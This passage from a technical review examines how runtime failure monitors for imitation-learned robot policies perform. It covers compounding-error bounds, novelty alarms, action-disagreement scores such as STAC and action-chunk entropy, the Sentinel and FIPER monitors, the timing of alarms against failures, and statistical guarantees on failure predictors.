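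Better sensing also can't reveal a bad action before the policy samples it, because the randomness comes from the policy, not the scene. It doesn't make a pause copied from the training data or a misleading background look unfamiliar if both were common in that data. In these cases, the monitor needs information about what the policy is doing or whether the task is progressing.

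## Why novelty alarms can come too late

When a policy's own mistakes make the scene unfamiliar, as with the dropped nut, a novelty alarm may come after the action that caused the failure. The delay depends on how quickly errors build up and how large they must be before they raise the novelty score.

### The cost of a first mistake

The standard analysis comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate its main result and propose a remedy. Suppose a behavior-cloning policy π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If a rollout lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

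J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10, or a tenth of the maximum for the whole rollout.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally where the T² comes from. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about εT²/2 steps when mistakes are rare. In the example, the expected loss is 4.9 steps, because 9.5% of rollouts contain a mistake and each of those loses about half its steps.

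The pessimism comes from measuring ε only on the expert's states, which leaves the policy's behaviour everywhere else unknown. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the policy run and asks the expert for the right action in each state that the policy reaches. The designer then retrains on all the data collected so far. If the error rate is ε on the policy's own states, the bound becomes

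J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can put things right at once, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 10. When the nut has rolled off the table, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 10. An error rate of 0.001 is also harder to achieve on the policy's own states, which are more varied than the expert's.

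The value of u also limits how much loss even a very prompt alarm can prevent, because u is the loss that remains when a person takes control one step after the mistake.

### An alarm seven steps late

The following model is invented, but it shows how an alarm can trail the error that matters. A gripper approaches a nut. Each step adds 1 mm of sideways error, and the existing error grows by 10%:

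eₜ = 1.1 eₜ₋₁ + 1, so eₜ = 10(1.1ᵗ − 1)

The grasp works if the error is at most 10 mm, but the novelty score crosses its threshold only at 30 mm. The error grows from 9.5 mm at step 7 to 11.4 mm at step 8. It reaches 31.8 mm at step 15, so the alarm comes seven steps after the error passes the 10 mm limit. If the monitor gets a new observation only every eight steps, the alarm comes at step 16.

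Changing the growth rate gives a less obvious result.

| Existing error at each step | Step that passes 10 mm | Step that passes 30 mm | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows by 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 steps |
| Grows by 10% | 8 | 15 | 7 steps |
| Stays the same | 11 | 31 | 20 steps |
| Shrinks by 5% | 14 | Never | No alarm |

When errors compound quickly, the failure comes sooner, but the delay between the failure and the alarm is shorter. When errors shrink by 5% a step, the total error levels off at 20 mm, enough to miss the nut but not to trigger the alarm. The monitor could not detect the failure until the gripper closed without the nut.

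With a threshold of 5 mm and 10% growth, the alarm would come at step 5, three steps before the decisive error. The alarm therefore comes before the decisive error only if its threshold is below the task's tolerance.

The threshold is likely to be above the tolerance for two reasons. First, demonstrations usually start with the nut in different places, so a gripper 20 mm to the left is in a familiar position and is wrong only relative to this nut. A score computed from the whole observation may barely change. Second, the designer calibrates the threshold on successful rollouts, and some of those will include grasps that were 8 or 9 mm off-centre. A threshold that rarely interrupts successes therefore has to be close to the tolerance, even if the score measures the error perfectly. The threshold can be lower if the policy's successes are much more precise than the task requires.

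### How quickly errors really grow

Newer theory shows that the T² penalty isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a deterministic expert and a single network used at every step, they show that the shortfall in expected reward is at most on the order of

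R log|Π| / n

R is the largest total reward in a rollout, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The rollout length, T, doesn't appear. If the robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, R is 1, and a longer task needs no more demonstrations unless its policy is also harder to learn. If every step can earn a reward, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with length.

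This result holds only if the set of policies includes the expert's own. Training a separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of T. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards to be comparable and found that longer rollouts didn't increase the shortfall.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such analyses require a closer match to the expert than a robot policy can achieve. A policy can choose exactly the expert's action when actions are discrete, but when they are continuous it will nearly always be slightly off. The theory therefore has to account for the later effects of these small differences.

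In some control problems, a smooth, deterministic policy's error during a rollout provably becomes exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data as the rollout gets longer. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell them apart. Each expert's actions would destabilise the other system, so a policy that imitates well on the demonstrations risks destabilising the system it is in. In simulations of a system built for the proof, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

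The proof has exceptions, including policies whose randomness depends on the state (such as diffusion policies), policies that execute action chunks, and demonstrations spread widely enough. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth. These are worst cases, and the walking-robot experiment is evidence that continuous actions don't always cause a penalty for length. Neither theory gives the growth rate for a particular robot.

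### Action chunks slow the drift

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that executing actions in chunks prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. The policy must execute several actions from each predicted chunk, not just the first, before taking a new observation. Many robot arms roughly meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each one. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's movements in some demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended, so the data show how to correct small deviations.

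*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how fast a policy's errors can grow in the worst case. It assumes smooth dynamics in which an existing offset carries over to the next step. If the policy reacts to the current state at every step, each reaction can add an error as large as the existing offset, so the error can double at every step. If the policy executes k actions chosen from one observation, all k reactions are to the offset at the start of the chunk, so the error can grow by a factor of k + 1 over the chunk. Over eight steps, the error can grow by a factor of 9 with chunking and 256 without it. For arms that follow absolute target positions, the paper finds that the growth is only quadratic in the length of the rollout.

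Lazzati and colleagues also show that the same bound holds for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old. The older observation helps because the robot had drifted less by then. On the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, these delayed policies succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for policies that used the current observation for each action. On Tool Hang, however, chunks did much better than a fixed delay (75.2% against 51.6%). Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to chunks combining predictions made with different delays, which has an effect like averaging several models.

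Most current policies output actions in chunks, so their errors probably grow slowly. In the drift model, slower error growth leads to fewer failures, but the novelty alarm comes later in the failures that still occur.

### Novelty from the scene and novelty from the policy

If something is unfamiliar from the first frame, the score can rise before the robot has moved. Römer and colleagues altered their test scenes at the start, for example by changing the size of the blocks or the shape of the T-shaped object. Random network distillation on the policy's features raised its alarms after 18% of the time limit on average, and after 2% for the T-shaped object. For rope folding, the figure was 44%. One of the changes there was to rotate the rope about its own axis, which alters how it bends and may become visible only once the robot starts folding. (They didn't mark the first wrong action, so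 these times don't show how far an alarm preceded the error.)

These alarms are early but not specific. On the T-shaped object, they separated failures from successes barely better than chance.

Novelty that the policy creates is better evidence that something is wrong in this rollout, but it tends to come later. Lazzati and colleagues describe a robot that has to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrators pause when the hand reaches the handle, near step 80, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't tell how long it has waited. At each step it moves with some probability and otherwise waits. Lazzati and colleagues found that this made the policy depart from the demonstrators' behaviour at the handle and then reach unfamiliar states. If the hand moves off before the grip is secure,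 the policy has taken the wrong action in a familiar scene, and a novelty score can rise only once the scene becomes unfamiliar.

Raising the threshold to stop false alarms about a green towel can also delay a correct alarm. If the towel does cause a failure, the novelty score won't cross the higher threshold until the policy's own errors have raised it further.

### Timing alarms against the failure

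To test whether an alarm came too late, researchers need to know when the failure happened, and they define that time differently. For *SAFE* (2025), annotators marked the point where they thought a person should take over. If the robot was stuck or kept missing its grasp, they marked a time a few seconds or a few attempts after the trouble began. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) computes the time from events in the rollout. It uses the earlier of the last time the object was dropped and the step by which a set share of successful rollouts had reached a phase that the failed rollout never reaches.

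An alarm could therefore count as early under SAFE's label but late under a label based on the first visible mistake. Even the first visible mistake may come after the action that caused the failure, as when an off-centre grip causes a slip several steps later.

The failure-time labels are also imprecise. *FailPatch* (2026) compares failure times chosen by a vision-language model with human labels for 200 rollouts. The two matched exactly in 112 rollouts and were within one action chunk of each other in 160. With labels like these, a lead or lag of less than about one chunk in a single rollout is weak evidence that an alarm was early or late. For example, the seven-step delay in the drift model is shorter than an eight-step chunk.

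*FailureSpot* (2026) reports that, at its most accurate setting, its alarms came before the average labelled start of failure. This is encouraging, but a comparison with an average doesn't show how many alarms came before the failure in their own rollouts. The detector also learns from labelled failures, so the result doesn't show that a novelty score would give alarms as early. ActProbe, which uses only the policy's actions, is tested partly on how well it separates successes from failures within the first quarter of a rollout. For a failed Square attempt that runs to the time limit, that quarter would be the first 100 steps, which is long enough for the robot to drop the nut.

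Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues look for the last moment at which the rollout can still succeed, rather than labelling a first mistake. They save the complete state of the simulator and policy between action chunks, then restore a saved state, try a response several times, and count the successes. With 16 trials, a state needs about 10 successes to count as recoverable. In one failed rollout, step 48 was the last recoverable checkpoint, and step 56 no longer qualified.

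They examined 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 had a checkpoint that was recoverable by letting the policy continue. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement. In the other 32, neither response met the recovery criterion at any checkpoint they tested, so an earlier alarm wouldn't have made either response reliable. Many of these failures may have been likely from the start, in which case a novelty alarm triggered by the altered scene could have come before any mistake.

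The monitors in that study track movement, actions or the policy's internal features, and none is a novelty score on observations. Researchers could use the same saved states to test whether novelty alarms come too late. They would compute a novelty score at every checkpoint and compare the first alarm with the last recoverable checkpoint, separately for scenes altered at the start and for familiar scenes. The theory and examples give reason to expect late alarms when the policy creates the novelty, but they don't show how late the alarms usually are.

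### Time to stop, hand over or recover

An alarm is useful if the response can still work by the time it takes effect:

alarm time + processing delay + response time ≤ last time at which the response works

Stopping is the fastest response. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s, and its policy takes 20 steps per second and receives a new observation every eight steps. A hazard that appears just after an observation goes unseen for 0.4 seconds, while the arm travels 20 cm. Computing the score takes another 0.04 seconds, which adds 2 cm, and braking at 5 m/s² adds 2.5 cm. To prevent a collision, the monitor would have to react to something visible when the arm was still about 25 cm away.

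Handing over to a person takes longer, because they may need several seconds to look at the scene and take the controls. Seven steps in this example last only 0.35 seconds. But if the robot can hold still safely, only the stop has to happen in time. A robot can usually pause before it grasps a nut, but pausing helps less once the nut is slipping or liquid is leaving a cup.

A late alarm can still be useful if the damage is reversible. In the drift model, the gripper has missed the nut by step 15, but a person could move the gripper back and try again. If the same error had pushed a glass off the table, the alarm would have come too late to prevent the breakage. An alarm used for stopping and resetting has no single deadline. Under Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' cost model, the saving is proportional to the time left in the failed attempt, so with their limit of 220 steps, an alarm at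 step 110 saves half as much as one at the start.

Automatic recovery often means moving back to an earlier state, which reverses the arm's drift but doesn't put a dropped object back in the gripper. The system in *Rewind-IL* (2026) compares the robot's current observation with stored examples of safe points in the task, such as a completed grasp. After an alarm, the robot returns to the last confirmed safe point and the policy plans again. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests recovery by replaying recorded actions until the robot is in the same faulty state each time. With a monitor triggering recovery, going back to an earlier state gave 77.0% success and a short learned correction gave 75.5%. Both did worse without the monitor.

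A success after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm helped, because the policy might have recovered by itself. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports that a learned correction helped on only one of four simulated tasks. On that task, about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. The paper recommends running a few hundred paired attempts before deployment, with and without the real correction in the same scene.

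## Monitoring the policy's actions and its progress

A policy proposes its actions before the robot moves, so a monitor that reads those actions might warn of an error before the scene looks unfamiliar. With a generative policy, the monitor can sample many action chunks from one observation and check whether they agree. The variance of the samples, the obvious measure of disagreement, is misleading when the task can be done in several valid ways.

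Suppose a gripper has to pass an obstacle. In one case, half of the sampled action chunks put it 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, and either route works. In another case, the samples are spread evenly over a 16 cm band centered on the obstacle. The standard deviation is 10 cm in the safe case and 4.6 cm in the dangerous one, so a monitor that stops the robot when variance is high would stop it in the wrong case.

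Agia and colleagues tested variance on the task of pushing a T-shaped block, where it performed poorly because successes and failures can both have widely spread actions. It also performed poorly on Close Box, a simulated task in which two mobile arms fold in the three lids of a box. It detected only 26% of failures there, although it raised no alarm on 96% of successes. Close Box offers fewer valid routes, so having multiple routes probably doesn't explain that result.

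### STAC: comparing overlapping chunks

STAC, the monitor mentioned earlier, can check whether successive chunks agree because a policy plans further ahead than it acts. On the T-shaped block task, each chunk covers 16 steps, and the robot executes the first eight before the policy plans again. The last eight steps of the old chunks therefore cover the same period as the first eight of the new ones. STAC samples a batch of chunks at each decision point and measures how much the planned actions for that shared period have changed.

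One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)], with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

Here a and a′ are samples from the old batch, b and b′ are samples from the new one, E is an average over pairs, and β sets how close two action sequences must be to count as similar. If both batches have the same distribution, the terms cancel and D is zero. Comparing whole batches reduced false alarms when the box had an unfamiliar size. STAC raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs, compared with only 27% for a simpler version that measured the distance from the chunk already being executed to the closest new sample.

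The monitor adds up these distances as the rollout continues and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts. They first removed successes with jittery or damaging behaviour, so the limit on false alarms applies only to successes without such behaviour. Calibrating on the human demonstrations instead of successful rollouts caused many more false alarms.

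The score also depends on how often the policy replans. On the T-shaped block task, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight steps before replanning, but 61% when it executed two. Agia and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the scene changes in two steps.

### Action-chunk entropy

Römer and colleagues measure disagreement within a single batch. Their score, action-chunk entropy, treats each future time step in the chunk separately. For each step, the monitor takes the gripper positions from all the sampled chunks and divides the space they occupy into cells. The cell width is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in the calibration rollouts. If p_c is the share of samples in cell c, the entropy for that step is

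E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum of E over all the steps in the chunk. Treating the steps separately keeps the calculation manageable. With ten cells in each of three dimensions, one step has 1,000 cells, but a joint histogram over an eight-step chunk would have 10²⁴.

In the obstacle example, two tight groups of equal size give an entropy of 1 bit per step. Samples spread evenly over eight cells give 3 bits, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly.

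Valid choices can still raise the entropy, however. In Römer and colleagues' stacking task, a policy equally likely to choose any of the six possible block arrangements could have an entropy of up to 2.6 bits per step, nearly as much as the scattered samples. Adding up the steps also counts the same choice repeatedly, so a decision to go left or right, which has 1 bit of entropy, contributes 8 bits over eight steps. A threshold calibrated on successful attempts can allow for this if similar choices come at similar times in each attempt. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that if the demonstrators varied widely, the threshold will be high and the monitor may miss failures.

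The two scores respond to different problems. The following hypothetical cases assume that k is 1 for samples in the same group and 0 otherwise, and that each group fits in one cell.

| Sampled actions at one decision point | At the next | STAC distance | Entropy per step, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 | 1 bit, then 0 |
| All left | All right | 2 | 0, then 0 |
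| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 | 1 bit, then 1 bit |
| Spread over eight places | Spread over the same eight | 0 | 3 bits, then 3 bits |
| All towards the wrong object | All towards the wrong object | 0 | 0, then 0 |

The top row shows a policy making an ordinary commitment to one route. Römer and colleagues object that STAC counts this as inconsistency, and in this example its STAC score is a quarter of that for a complete reversal. Of the two measures, only STAC detects the reversal, and only entropy detects a policy that stays undecided. Neither detects a policy that confidently heads for the wrong object.

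### Sentinel: adding a check on progress

Agia and colleagues designed their full monitor, Sentinel, to address this last problem. They divide failures into erratic ones, which STAC is meant to detect, and task-progression failures, in which the robot stalls, drifts away or consistently does the wrong thing. Sentinel monitors for task-progression failures with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does.

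The vision-language model receives a video of the rollout so far, at about one frame per second, along with the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. As prompted, it writes questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answers them, assesses whether the robot can still finish in time, and chooses "ok" or "failure". The model's descriptions were more accurate when it wrote its own questions than when the questions were supplied.

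On Close Box, GPT-4o flagged every successful run as a failure when it saw only the latest frame, because it couldn't tell whether the lids had been closed.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies for four tasks. In some rollouts, the objects had unfamiliar sizes or positions. Two of the tasks were the T-shaped block and Close Box. In the third, a simulated task called Cover Object, two arms lay a cloth over a box. In the fourth, a real mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. The policy for Cover Object tends to let go of the cloth too early, but smoothly. The team calibrated STAC on 50 successes for each simulated task and 10 for the real one.

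Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successes left alone.

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close Box, erratic failures | 99%, 94% | 77%, 91% | 100%, 87% |
| Cover Object | 12%, 93% | 85%, 93% | 88%, 89% |
| Push Chair (real, 20 rollouts) | 80%, 90% | 90%, 100% | 100%, 90% |

In Cover Object, STAC missed nearly all the failures and the video check caught most of them. Agia and colleagues also ran Close Box with changes that mainly caused task-progression failures. Across these two tests, STAC caught 44% of failures and Sentinel caught 93%, but Sentinel's false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. They report that Sentinel detected over 97% of failures overall, and 18% more than either STAC or the video check alone.

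Adding the second detector doesn't always help. In the erratic Close Box test, it caught the remaining 1% of failures but interrupted another 7% of successes, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. This is the usual drawback of an "either" rule. If the two detectors raised false alarms independently, about 86% of successes (94% × 91%) would go uninterrupted, close to the 87% observed.

The video check also depended heavily on which model was used. GPT-4o worked best on Close Box, but on Cover Object it flagged 95% of successes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked best on Cover Object, where Agia and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts, two of which included a successful example. On Close Box it flagged 55% of failures and 65% of successes, which is worse than chance. The table uses the better model for each task, so a designer who had to choose one model in advance should expect worse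 results. These were 2024 models, and Agia and colleagues expected later ones to be more reliable and to differ less from each other.

A larger concern is that the alarms came late. In the erratic Close Box test, GPT-4o's alarms came about 21 seconds into a 24-second limit, and on Cover Object the video check's alarms came at 12 seconds out of 13. These times are points in the recording and exclude the model's response time, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o. On Close Box, the answer would therefore arrive after the rollout had ended.

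A timer set to 21 seconds would have caught every Close Box failure, since failed rollouts run to the time limit. Its only false alarms would have been on successes that needed the last three seconds. Agia and colleagues don't report this comparison. They say that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them, and that stalled progress is usually less urgent than erratic movement. But an alarm three seconds before the robot would stop anyway saves little time.

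### FIPER: requiring unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

FIPER, Römer and colleagues' monitor, uses the opposite rule and raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. One score uses random network distillation on the policy's embedding to measure how unfamiliar the observation is, and the other is action-chunk entropy. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent decision points before comparing it with its threshold. Römer and colleagues reason that a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, and may briefly be uncertain in a familiar one, but is likely to fail when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar scene.

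Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. Many of the test rollouts had altered objects, targets or starting positions. The rollouts for the T-shaped block and chair tasks came from Agia and colleagues' published data.

The table shows balanced accuracy. The third column gives the score a perfect detector of altered scenes would achieve, calculated from the reported success rates. The fourth gives the best score among PCA-kmeans, logpZO and random network distillation for each task, though a designer could pick the best method only after seeing the results.

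| Task | Test rollouts | Perfect detector of altered scenes | Best novelty score | STAC | Entropy alone | FIPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 400 | 63% | 67% | 48% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 59% | 75% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| T-shaped block | 300 | 56% | 58% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Rope (real) | 20 | 50% | 72% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Chair (real) | 20 | 50% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 96% |
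| Average | | 56% | 73% | 68% | 74% | 78% |

FIPER has the highest average, and no single novelty score averages more than 69%. FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successes. (One table in an earlier version of the paper puts the share of failures caught at 91%.) On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the time limit, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC.

These results are good evidence that FIPER measures more than novelty. A perfect detector of altered scenes would do much worse than FIPER on the stacking and T-shaped block tasks, where the test included many failures in familiar scenes and many successes in altered ones. On Sorting, however, FIPER would beat such a detector by only 3 points.

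Römer and colleagues also compared average scores. Both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher for failures in unaltered scenes than for successes in altered ones, the relevant comparison for benign novelty. The gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for action-based scores than for observation-based ones. But a gap in averages doesn't guarantee a good alarm. They found that PCA-kmeans had low accuracy despite the difference between its average scores.

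### Where FIPER's advantage comes from

On Sorting and Stacking, the tasks with the largest test sets, a novelty score matched or slightly beat FIPER. LogpZO was 1 point better on Sorting, and PCA-kmeans was 2 points better on Stacking and raised its alarms earlier. FIPER's average benefits most from the two real tasks, which count as much as the others but have only 20 rollouts each.

Entropy alone does nearly as well as FIPER on all three simulated tasks. On Stacking, it caught 84% of failures and raised no alarm in 61% of successes. Requiring novelty as well only raised the second figure to 62%. On the rope task, waiting for both signals delayed the average alarm from 13% of the time limit to 33%. Adding novelty had its clearest benefit on the chair task, where the share of successes with no alarm rose from 60% to 93%.

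Novelty contributes so little in simulation probably because its threshold is too easy to cross. When Römer and colleagues raised an alarm if either signal exceeded its threshold, only 5% of successes went unflagged, compared with 65% when they required both. A success goes unflagged under the "both" rule if at least one signal stays below its threshold throughout, and under either rule if both signals do. The shares of successes that entropy and novelty would each leave unflagged on their own can therefore add up to at most 5% + 65% = 70%. Entropy on its own left 56% unflagged (with a slightly different window), so novelty on its own would have left at most about 14% unflagged.

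Römer and colleagues interpret FIPER's 92% detection rate as support for the idea that failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. At these settings, the novelty signal crossed its threshold in nearly all failures, but it also did so in roughly 86% or more of successes, so the crossings are weak evidence for this idea.

The 5% figure also depends on the threshold. With a constant threshold, the "either" rule raised no alarm on 43% of successes and caught 93% of failures. Römer and colleagues suggest this rule for robots that could hurt people or damage expensive equipment, where a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

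### Settings chosen on the test tasks

Choosing settings on the test tasks, as Römer and colleagues did, may favour FIPER. A method with one window of 1 to 50 decision points and three threshold types has 150 possible settings. FIPER has two windows, and the best ones were 25 and 50 points long. If they tried every pair of lengths, FIPER had 7,500 possible settings, and so more chances to fit these tasks. Choosing the settings on four tasks and testing on the fifth would remove this advantage.

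They did avoid another kind of selection by averaging over ten target false-alarm rates instead of reporting the best one. They also kept each method's settings the same for all five tasks, which limits how closely any method could be tuned to a single task.

Constant thresholds and conformal bands can guarantee a limit on FIPER's false alarms, but the selected thresholds, which are set separately for each step and produced the 78% in the table, cannot. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds, so if each threshold is guaranteed to limit false alarms to 10%, FIPER's limit is also 10%. (If either signal could raise an alarm, the limit would be 20%.) The main text sets the per-step thresholds at a percentile of the calibration scores, but the appendix uses the scores' mean and standard deviation, so anyone reproducing them would need to check which definition applies.

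Römer and colleagues say that 78% may be too low for an assembly line, where both missed failures and false alarms are costly. They tested only single-task policies, not VLAs. They also note that sampling 30 or more chunks at each decision point could be difficult on a mobile robot with limited computing power.

### Confident errors

Because FIPER requires both signals, it also can't detect failures where the policy is consistently wrong. If all the sampled chunks drop the cloth in the same wrong place, the entropy is close to zero. FIPER then raises no alarm, however unfamiliar the scene is, unless the window still includes earlier uncertainty. It would also miss a failure where the sampled chunks disagree but the novelty score is low.

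FIPER's five tasks don't test this weakness well, since uncertain actions accompanied most of their failures. Cover Object would be a harder test, because Agia and colleagues describe the failures there as cases where the policy commits to a wrong action. A policy can be uncertain in the same way at every decision point, so STAC's 12% on this task doesn't directly predict how entropy would do.

Whether to require an alarm from both detectors or accept one from either should depend on how the detectors behave. Sentinel's detectors each flag only a minority of successful runs and catch different failures, so accepting an alarm from either makes sense. Requiring both makes sense for FIPER because each of its detectors raises many false alarms. A designer could also combine the two approaches by using FIPER for uncertain actions and a separate progress check for confident errors. Neither group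 tested this combination, and the progress check would need to be much faster than Sentinel's to prevent an error instead of reporting it.

### Why STAC ranks differently across papers

In Agia and colleagues' test on the T-shaped block, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer and colleagues measured 71% for STAC on rollouts from the same published dataset. Averaged over their five tasks, STAC performed about as well as logpZO and random network distillation. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on other simulated tasks, STAC ranked among the top three methods slightly more than half the time.

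Much of the difference on the T-shaped block probably comes from how the papers add up the distances. Agia and colleagues keep a running total over the whole rollout, while Römer and colleagues chose a setting for STAC that adds up only the last 15 decision points. A running total keeps growing, so it tends to be higher in longer rollouts. The average rollout length and success rates that Römer and colleagues report imply that successes on this task lasted about 18 decision points, compared with 38 for failures that ran to the limit. Even if the policy were equally inconsistent in both, the total for a failure would be about twice as high.

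Römer and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that running totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer, so their alarms are accurate but late. Other results fit this explanation. When Agia and colleagues used a running total, a novelty score based on embedding similarity also did well on the T-shaped block task, but three novelty scores were close to chance on it in Römer and colleagues' tests.

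Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Agia and colleagues used running totals for all the scores they compared with STAC, and STAC still did best on this task. Failures on Cover Object also ran to the time limit, but STAC missed most of them.

The number of sampled chunks may matter too. Agia and colleagues found that STAC needs larger batches when there are more valid ways to do a task, and used 256 chunks for the T-shaped block and the chair. Römer and colleagues used the same batch size for those two tasks, but only 30 to 32 chunks for the other three. In their tests, STAC's balanced accuracy was 71% and 88% with the large batches, and 48%, 66% and 67% with the small ones. Two of the tasks with small batches also used shorter chunks, with four overlapping steps instead of eight or twelve.

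Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's poor results to the tasks, most of which require the policy to choose between several valid options, because STAC penalises the moment of choice. That is plausible, but the tasks where STAC did worst also had the fewest samples, so their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The ranking also depends on the threshold and the measure of success. On Square, STAC raised alarms much earlier with Xu and colleagues' time-varying band than with its original constant threshold. Römer and colleagues selected settings by timestep-wise accuracy, which penalises late alarms, so a running total would do badly even if it eventually caught every failure. A fairer comparison would test every score with the same options for windows, thresholds and batch sizes, and include a plain timer to show how much of each result comes from rollout length.

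## Training a failure predictor on recorded failures

Novelty and action disagreement are indirect signs of failure. A more direct method is to record rollouts of the policy, label each one a success or a failure, and train a model to tell them apart. The model takes the camera images or the policy's internal features up to the current step and outputs a failure score. The designer sets a threshold on the score as before, usually from successful rollouts.

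In principle, a predictor trained on recorded successes and failures can correct both kinds of error that novelty scores make. If the recordings include successes with green towels, the predictor can learn that green towels are harmless. If off-centre grips often lead to drops in the recordings, it can learn that those grips are risky even though they look familiar.

### One label for hundreds of steps

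Labeling each rollout as a success or failure takes little work, because benchmarks already check the outcome. But training the predictor requires a target at every step, and the label doesn't show when the failure began. If a nut slips at step 90 of a 400-step attempt, for example, the designer could set the targets in several ways.

| Labelling method | Step 40 | Step 100 | Step 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
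| Copy the rollout's label to every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mark the start of the failure by hand | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the label assigns a target of 1 to the normal approach at step 40. With unlimited data, this would do no harm, because the model's best output would be the share of rollouts that fail after a similar moment. For a policy that fails in 10% of attempts, a normal approach would score about 0.1 and a nut on the table close to 1. With only a few dozen failures, however, a network can memorise them, and it may learn to treat the nut's starting positions in those rollouts as signs of failure.

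Elapsed time can also mislead the model. Nearly all the late steps in the data come from failures, so a model that can infer how long the robot has been working can get good results just by tracking elapsed time, much as STAC's running totals did.

Marking the start of each failure by hand gives better targets, but it is slow, and definitions of when a failure starts vary. Human takeovers provide another kind of label, which the next section covers.

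### Guarantees on missed failures and false alarms

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues avoid step labels by judging each rollout as a whole. They run a fixed policy in many training environments. A prediction is correct if the predictor raises an alarm at any step before a failure, or raises none during a successful rollout. They can treat each rollout as one data point in the statistical analysis because the environments are sampled independently, whereas consecutive images within a rollout aren't independent.

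The guarantee uses PAC-Bayes theory, like the cost bound described earlier, but the prior P₀ and the posterior P are now distributions over predictors instead of policies. After training on N environments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error rate on new environments is at most

training error + R, where R = √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N)

The researchers first train P₀ on separate data to keep the KL divergence between P and P₀ small. The bound covers the average over predictors drawn from P, so in simulation they draw a new predictor for each test environment.

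A low overall error rate can hide missed failures. The paper gives a simple example in which 12.5% of attempts fail and the predictor with the lowest overall error never raises an alarm. Farid, Snyder and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms. When failures are rarer than successes, the bound on the miss rate is the training miss rate plus

R/p + (5/3) √((1 − p) ln(2/δ) / Np)

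where p is a cautious estimate of the share of rollouts that fail. The bound on false alarms divides R by the share of successes instead, so it is usually tighter.

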